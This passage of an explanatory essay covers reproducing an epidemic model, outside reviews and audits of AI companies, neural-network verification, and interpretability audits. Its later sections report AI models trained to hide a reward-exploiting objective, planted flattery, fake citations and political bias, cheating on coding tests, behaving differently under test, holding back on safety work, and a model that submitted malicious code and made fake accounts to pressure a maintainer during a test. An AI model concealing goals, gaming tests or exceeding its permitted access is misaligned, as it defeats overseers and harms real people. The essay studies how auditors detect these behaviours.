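Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, checked Report 9, and CODECHECK (2020) published the certificate on 29 May. He ran the new version of the program and summarised the output with scripts from Ferguson. According to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, his summary files were identical to Ferguson's, and most of the numbers were within 5% of those in Report 9. The numbers differed slightly because the new version used different population data, averaged ten runs instead of relying on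 one, and now gave the same results each time it was run with the same seed and number of parallel threads.

This answered the charge that nobody could reproduce the results. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) went further in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* and reproduced Report 9 exactly with the original, unreleased program. They succeeded only on Microsoft's cloud service, and their attempts on a Linux machine failed.

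Nüst and Eglen describe their checks as verification but not validation. They use "verification" to mean only that the code produces the output its authors reported. Engineers usually mean more by the word. A program with a bug will pass a codecheck if it gives the same wrong numbers every time. The University of Cambridge said that Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology.

Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, also reran the model and got essentially the same results. But they noticed that the input file for one combination of measures left universities open, although Report 9 describes that policy as closing them. Rerunning the model with the same file would reproduce the numbers without revealing this discrepancy.

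### Why the forecasts remained in doubt

Cases multiply in an epidemic, so small errors in the inputs grow. If cases double every three days, one case becomes 1,024 in 30 days. If they double every four days, it becomes 181. A program can do both calculations correctly, so running it again won't show which doubling time is right.

Edeling and colleagues measured how much such uncertainty matters in CovidSim, which has 940 inputs. They left out those that were irrelevant to COVID-19 or seemed to have little effect, explored 60 of the rest, and kept 19. They gave each of the 19 a plausible range and considered two scenarios in which the government imposes restrictions whenever intensive care admissions pass a threshold. For each scenario, they ran the program 3,000 times with values from across the ranges.

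For the first scenario, Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths. The average over the new runs was nearly twice as high, with a small chance of five or six times as many deaths as in the report. Relative to its average, the output varied about three times as much as the inputs did. In the second scenario, which had looser restrictions, it varied twice as much as the inputs.

Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on people's contacts, and the delay before people with suspected infections isolated. So a checker with limited time would learn more from studying the evidence for these inputs than from reading most of the code.

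In both scenarios, even these wide ranges failed to match what happened. Most predictions were too low, and the simulated epidemic started too slowly. The ranges also leave out uncertainty about the reproduction number (how many people each case infects at the start), which Edeling and colleagues fixed at 2.4 in one scenario and 2.6 in the other. Rice and colleagues found that the model fitted British deaths well with a value between 3 and 3.5.

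That is some evidence that the model's structure was reasonable. It is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because they chose the value after seeing the deaths, and they acknowledge that changing other inputs could also have produced a good fit. No one could test the report's most famous prediction, because the government did act.

The prediction of hundreds of thousands of deaths hardly depends on CovidSim. Rice and colleagues point out that a disease that kills about 1% of those it infects will kill that many in a population of 70 million with no immunity. If four-fifths of them catch it, 560,000 die. The case for acting was therefore much stronger than the case for any particular number, such as 8,700. Edeling and colleagues note that Ferguson's team never claimed that its inputs would reproduce the deaths of the following months.

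Another Imperial model, which estimated how well lockdowns had worked across Europe, had a similar history. Eglen (2020) reproduced all its main findings. Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed* reports that Swedish researchers then argued in *Nature* that the model had fundamental shortcomings and couldn't support the published conclusions. Both could be right, because Eglen checked the computation and the Swedish researchers disputed what the results meant.

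### Reviewing an AI company from inside

Imperial released a version of its code, so anyone who doubted Report 9 could test it. The companies that build the most advanced AI models keep most of the relevant evidence secret, so outside reviewers usually need permission to see it.

The best-known reviewer is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw text those models write while reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

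In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates AI research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the overall argument left out the possibility of AI research speeding up substantially.

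The same report relied heavily on evidence the public can't see, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. METR later returned to the subject in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

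A company may have good reasons to keep such evidence secret, but readers then can't check the conclusions that depend on it. They can ask whether METR is competent and whether it had reason to slant its conclusions, but they can't look for mistakes in the data or try a different analysis. A second reviewer with the same access could run those checks without publishing anything secret.

METR seems to have technical independence by IEEE's definitions. Its managerial independence is harder to judge, because a company that chooses which records to hand over also partly decides what the reviewer examines. A developer may forget a relevant record, or could dishonestly leave out the worst evidence, like the developers who published 17 of their 20 tests.

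### What auditors would need

An audit is an examination of a system by people who did not build it. AI companies have mostly been free to decline audits, but that may change in Europe. Fortune (2026) reports that some people read the EU's AI Act and its code of practice as implying a need for independent auditors.

"Independent auditor" can mean many things, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, outsiders do some testing with limited access, much as they do now. Higher levels give them more access and cover more of the company's work. At the fourth level, auditors check continuously and use methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

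The errors auditors can find depend on how much access they have. If they can only send questions to a finished model, they can observe what it does in the cases they think of, but they need the training records to tell whether the company trained it on their test questions. They need internal messages or interviews to find out whether staff ignored a warning. Technical methods for examining the network itself also require access, usually to the weights.

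Companies object that every additional person with access could leak valuable or dangerous information. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have to keep some details confidential, but see this as a reason for audits, since an auditor can examine under secure conditions what the company can't publish. That seems right for most records, although the public still has to rely on the auditor's word, as METR's readers do.

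The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments can complement but not replace a company's own safety work. This is reasonable up to a point, since employees know the system better and can fix what they find. IEEE also considers familiarity the main advantage of internal checkers, but warns that they may overlook errors because they share the developers' assumptions, and that colleagues may pressure them to be lenient.

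Paying auditors is a harder problem, because an auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits knows that a harsh report may lose it next year's contract. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every company and assign the auditors itself. This would meet IEEE's test for financial independence, but the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well, and Fortune notes that finding enough qualified auditors is itself difficult. Many of the people who understand these systems best have worked for the companies that build them. Miles Brundage, for example, who co-founded the auditing institute AVERI, was OpenAI's policy chief.

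Auditors also need standards to compare a company against. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines an audit as verifying a company's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor can do the first part now, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's evidence didn't support the company's conclusion. The second part is much harder because there are no standards for auditing the safety and security of AI, as *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports. Without them, a company can pass an audit more easily by promising less.

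## What can be checked in a large neural network

An auditor with full access to a language model can read every weight and record every number computed in a run. But nobody has written down what each number should be, so the auditor has nothing to compare the record with. Suppose the model outputs "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Someone could redo all the arithmetic behind that answer without finding a mistake, and a cryptographic proof of the run would be valid, even though the correct answer is Canberra.

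### Steps without a specification

In the coffee program, the number 0.9 comes from an equation, so a reader can check it. Training might set one of a network's weights to 0.0317, but a reader has no equation to check whether it should be 0.0318 instead. The code specifies the arithmetic, and the developers can say roughly how they want the finished network to behave, but there is no specification for anything in between.

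In *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, the philosopher Grünke argues that simulations and learned models are opaque in different ways. Simulations are opaque because they are complex, but people can still learn from them. Machine learning can also have what Grünke calls model-opacity, where it is unclear what the trained model has picked up from its data. Grünke thinks this kind of opacity could be fundamental. In one of the thesis's examples, a traditional chess program scores positions with rules that people wrote, such as a rook being worth about five pawns, and a player can dispute those rules. A program based on a neural network scores them with weights that contain no explicit rule to dispute.

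The difference between a neural network and a climate model is partly one of degree. For some of a climate model's cloud formulas, no theory determines the correct output, and the model's kludges have no specification of their own. But a programmer can read what a cloud formula computes, and a modeller can find it in the code and switch it off.

According to a 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber, Humphreys compared neural networks with simulations about thirty years ago. The argument was that physicists already used some simulations that were inscrutable in practice, so inscrutability alone was no reason to reject neural networks. That is a fair point about usefulness, but the physicists knew what their simulations were supposed to compute.

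Another 2026 post, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, says that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorder that investigators use to work out why a plane crashed. In one sense they could easily have one, since ByteDance's engineers already replay training steps and compare every digit. But a flight recorder helps because investigators know what the plane's speed and altitude should have been, and there are no such reference values for the numbers inside a network.

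### Bound propagation

People can still specify what a network's output should be for a whole range of inputs, and then try to prove that the network always produces it. The usual method is bound propagation, which works out how large or small each number in the network can get.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, each anywhere between −1 and 1. Its one hidden layer has two neurons:

a = max(0, x + y)

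b = max(0, x − y)

The output is a + b. Neural networks often replace negative numbers with 0 in this way, an operation called ReLU. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 3, which testing alone can't show because there are infinitely many inputs.

The simplest approach passes a range of values through the network. The sum x + y lies between −2 and 2, so a lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of b, so the output is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove what the engineer wants. It allows a and b to both be 2, which can't happen, because a reaches 2 only when y is 1 and b reaches 2 only when y is −1.

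Better tools keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. For any u between −2 and 2, max(0, u) is never above the straight line u/2 + 1. Therefore

a + b ≤ (x + y)/2 + 1 + (x − y)/2 + 1 = x + 2

The y cancels, and x is at most 1, so the output never exceeds 3, although the true maximum is 2. If the engineer needs a tighter limit, the tool can treat negative and positive values of x separately. The straight lines then fit more closely, which lowers the proven limit to about 2.67, and more splits bring it closer to 2.

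Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or returns 0, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, too many for any machine to test one by one. Bound propagation can handle a huge number of patterns at once, and splits them up only where the bounds are too loose.

### What verification tools can prove

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. These are four of the networks:

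| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice is right for a whole range of positions and speeds |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Variations on a sentence get the same label |
| Image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label |

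The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLU neurons each. When researchers first checked them, some properties took days to check and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each property.

The winning tool in the 2025 neural network verification competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. However, the participants help choose the problems, and each set has to fit into a limited computing time. The largest network was the same as the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A language model with 10¹¹ parameters is about 700 times as large as that network. One set of problems uses transformers, the design behind language models, but its proposers cut them down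 to two or three layers.

The properties are also narrow. A typical property is that an image keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, such as 1/255 of the full brightness range. The proof covers only that image and its near neighbours, so a different image needs a new proof. Networks trained to make such proofs possible can be quite inaccurate. In one of the 2026 benchmarks, a network labelled 57% of the original test images correctly. The tool could guarantee for only 35% of the images that the label stays correct under every change of up to 8/255 per pixel.

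Such a proof may cover only a small part of a language system, as the sentence classifier shows. A larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, 30 of which go into the classifier. The tools prove that the classifier gives the right label to every point in a box drawn around known variations of the sentence. The proof doesn't cover the larger model, which could place a new paraphrase outside the box.

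Verification tools have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The winner did this once, and the worst tool did it 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers therefore include some problems whose answers they already know. One set contains problems with counterexamples that are hard to find, so any tool that claims to have proved that none exists is wrong. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect results, although an AI system, Claude Code, wrote it over two months.

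Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with limited precision, so an input very close to the limit may pass in the proof and fail on the computer. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs, because a tool could use one to "refute" a property that another tool had correctly proved. They would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

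### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted a guarantee about a network's performance that covers all its inputs. They asked whether a proof can be shorter if it uses knowledge of the procedure the network follows, which mechanistic interpretability attempts to work out from the network's weights.

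Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. With eight numbers, there would be 281 trillion possible inputs.

The procedure found in the weights is simple. The network gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies whatever it attends to into the output. If the input contains 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets nearly all the rest, so the network returns 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

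A proof can take advantage of this. Instead of trying every list, it considers only lists with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst about their order. Other proofs use more of the explanation and take still less computation:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

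The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, but the shorter proofs guarantee less of that accuracy.

Gross and colleagues trace much of the loss to what they call structureless errors, small leftover effects that look like noise. Suppose 100 of these errors each shift a score by 0.1 up or down. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically around 1. A proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 4, the network will almost never go wrong, but the proof can't rule out a wrong answer. The problem gets worse as networks grow, because errors from one part feed into the next.

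Researchers can also use the method to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn any explanation of a network's mechanism into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum score. A mistaken explanation can make the guarantee weaker but not false. The paper cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

Size is only one obstacle to verifying language models. Another is that some tasks have no complete specification. "Return the largest number" has one, so a computer can score every answer against it, but nobody has a comparable rule for whether a page of medical advice is good.

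### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

For larger networks, researchers usually look for partial explanations and test them by experiment. They first look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name.

A single neuron often has no clear meaning because it takes part in several patterns. Suppose a layer has three neurons, the pattern for "Texas" is (1, 0, 1), and the pattern for "capital city" is (0, 1, 1). If the neurons' activity is (2, 1, 3), it is two parts "Texas" plus one part "capital city". The third neuron belongs to both patterns, so its activity alone doesn't show which of them is present. Researchers find such patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each layer's activity from a few patterns out of a large collection. People or other AI systems then name the patterns by looking at the texts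 that activate them.

A circuit is a group of connected parts that do a recognisable job, such as attending to the largest number and copying it. An attribution graph shows how a circuit works on one prompt. Its points are the features active on that prompt, and its arrows show how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published many of these graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to the answer, Austin. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

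Such interventions resemble the one used to trace an error in Southern Hemisphere heat flow to simulated clouds. Gross and colleagues thought that the order of the numbers didn't affect their networks' attention, so they intervened by setting to zero the part of the calculation that depends on order. Average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, which supports their explanation.

An intervention shows whether a part of the network matters in the cases tested, but not whether the explanation is complete, because the network might use a different mechanism on another prompt. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. People chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the model's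 behaviour the graphs explain.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

Usually, nobody knows everything that an inspection method should find in a neural network. Researchers can get around this by planting something in a network and asking others to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the way its answers were scored, and trained it further to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

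This is encouraging, but four teams and one model are a very small sample. The experiment is also hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't search for it again. Researchers gave the same task to AI systems, which can start each attempt without knowing the answer. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single AI investigator found the objective 13% of the time. It could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its features, and the last two abilities were key to its success.

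The investigator tended to settle on an early guess. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If the attempts had been independent and a correct answer easy to recognise, four attempts would have been enough to reach that rate. The limited gain suggests that the investigators kept making the same mistakes, or that it was hard to tell the right finding from the wrong ones. Anthropic warns that it developed and tested the investigator on the same model, so the figures may not apply to other models.

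AuditBench contains 56 models to search for planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues made them from an open model with 70 billion parameters, planting one of 14 behaviours in each. One version always flatters the user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour, and then used two methods to train the models not to reveal it.

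An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end. It counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Some of the results were:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and completing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
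| Conversation, and changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the second and third rows, another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the investigator. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation.

Tools that read the network's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit on average. On the easiest group of models, the five internal tools together raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Altering the models to make them more honest did the most harm. The altered models often generated false confessions, and the investigator wasted time on them.

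The results are more favourable in some individual cases, such as that of a model that was sceptical of laws to regulate AI. Using conversation alone, the investigator discovered this scepticism in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. But two of the prompting tools each led to success in 15.

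In another case, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the investigator find this. When the investigator made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

Investigators sometimes missed a problem even when they had the right evidence. One investigator could see that a model had features for competitive programming problems, but asked it general questions about puzzles and missed that it cheated on programming tests.

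These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that internal tools were key. Differences in how the audited models were trained may explain much of this. AuditBench's internal tools helped most on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, a technique based on the one Marks and colleagues used. The investigator was also a relatively small model, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of the tools.

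Both experiments test only for behaviours that someone planted on purpose. Narrow training of this kind can leave unusually clear traces, so behaviours that arise during ordinary training may be harder to find. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an auditor of a real model wouldn't know which of the ten was right.

### Networks that behave differently under test

A climate model cannot detect whether a run is a test or a forecast, but ordinary software sometimes can. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for instance, contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Someone could find this behaviour by reading the relevant lines of code, but a language model may learn to detect tests without anyone having written such lines.

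A model that can recognise tests undermines the statistics of testing. Passing 300 random tests shows with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%, but only if the model behaves the same way in use. If it recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well on those regardless of how it behaves in use, only the other 15 measure its normal behaviour, and the tester doesn't know which 15 they are. At the same confidence level, 15 passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%.

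An unusually serious incident occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

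Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had during the original incident, and gave invalid justifications for this. A belief that nobody was at risk can't excuse all the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person unconnected with the test didn't make it attack less often.

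So the model's written reasoning does not reliably show why it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even if the model writes that it thinks it is in a simulation. They found similar results with other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested. They may have improved, or they may have become better at recognising tests, and the number of attacks doesn't show which. The same difficulty affects AISI's tests of whether models will continue sabotage that is already under way. Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, but AISI advises caution about such results, partly because models increasingly notice when they are being evaluated.

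More realistic tests should help. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor instructions, tools and code from actual use. The tests' score for passing as real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the rate at which models cheated on the tasks didn't change significantly. That is mildly reassuring about this kind of cheating, although most of the tests were still easy to tell apart from real use.

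Comparing two sets of tasks could also reveal a model that quietly holds back on some kinds of work. Suppose a developer gives a model two sets of 100 equally hard programming tasks, and tells it that one set is for making AI more capable and the other for safety research. If the model completes 60 in the first set and only 40 in the second, the stated purpose has probably affected its work.

This comparison works like a metamorphic test, since the two scores should agree whatever the right score is. It wouldn't explain the gap, though, and someone has to think of making it. The safety tasks alone would probably not reveal the gap, because a model that abandons a working solution can look much like one that can't find any.

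### How far to rely on a network's internals

Researchers have a good reason to inspect a model's internals. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, they can't tell from its test answers how it behaves elsewhere. But the recognition has to happen somewhere in the network, so they might find the features involved, suppress them and see whether the behaviour changes. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 experiment in which auditors who could see only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

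A feature for "this is a test" may not drive the behaviour. Mythos 5 often called its targets simulated, yet telling it that they were real didn't reduce the attacks. Suppressing the idea of a simulation might not have reduced them either. The false confessions in AuditBench show that changing a network's internal activity can also create new behaviour, which an auditor could mistake for behaviour the network already had.

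AISI's response to the incident included better containment, which doesn't depend on understanding the model. AISI thinks a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Containment limits the damage during testing, but a deployed model needs access to real people and systems to be useful.

Internal inspection is therefore more useful for raising suspicions than for clearing a model. If a feature suggests that a model opposes AI regulation, an auditor can test this by asking the model about particular laws. But a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour. On AuditBench's hardest models, the average success rate across tools was 22%. If an auditor initially thought there was a 50% chance of a hidden behaviour, finding nothing at that success rate would lower the estimate only to 44%, even if the audit never raised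 false alarms.
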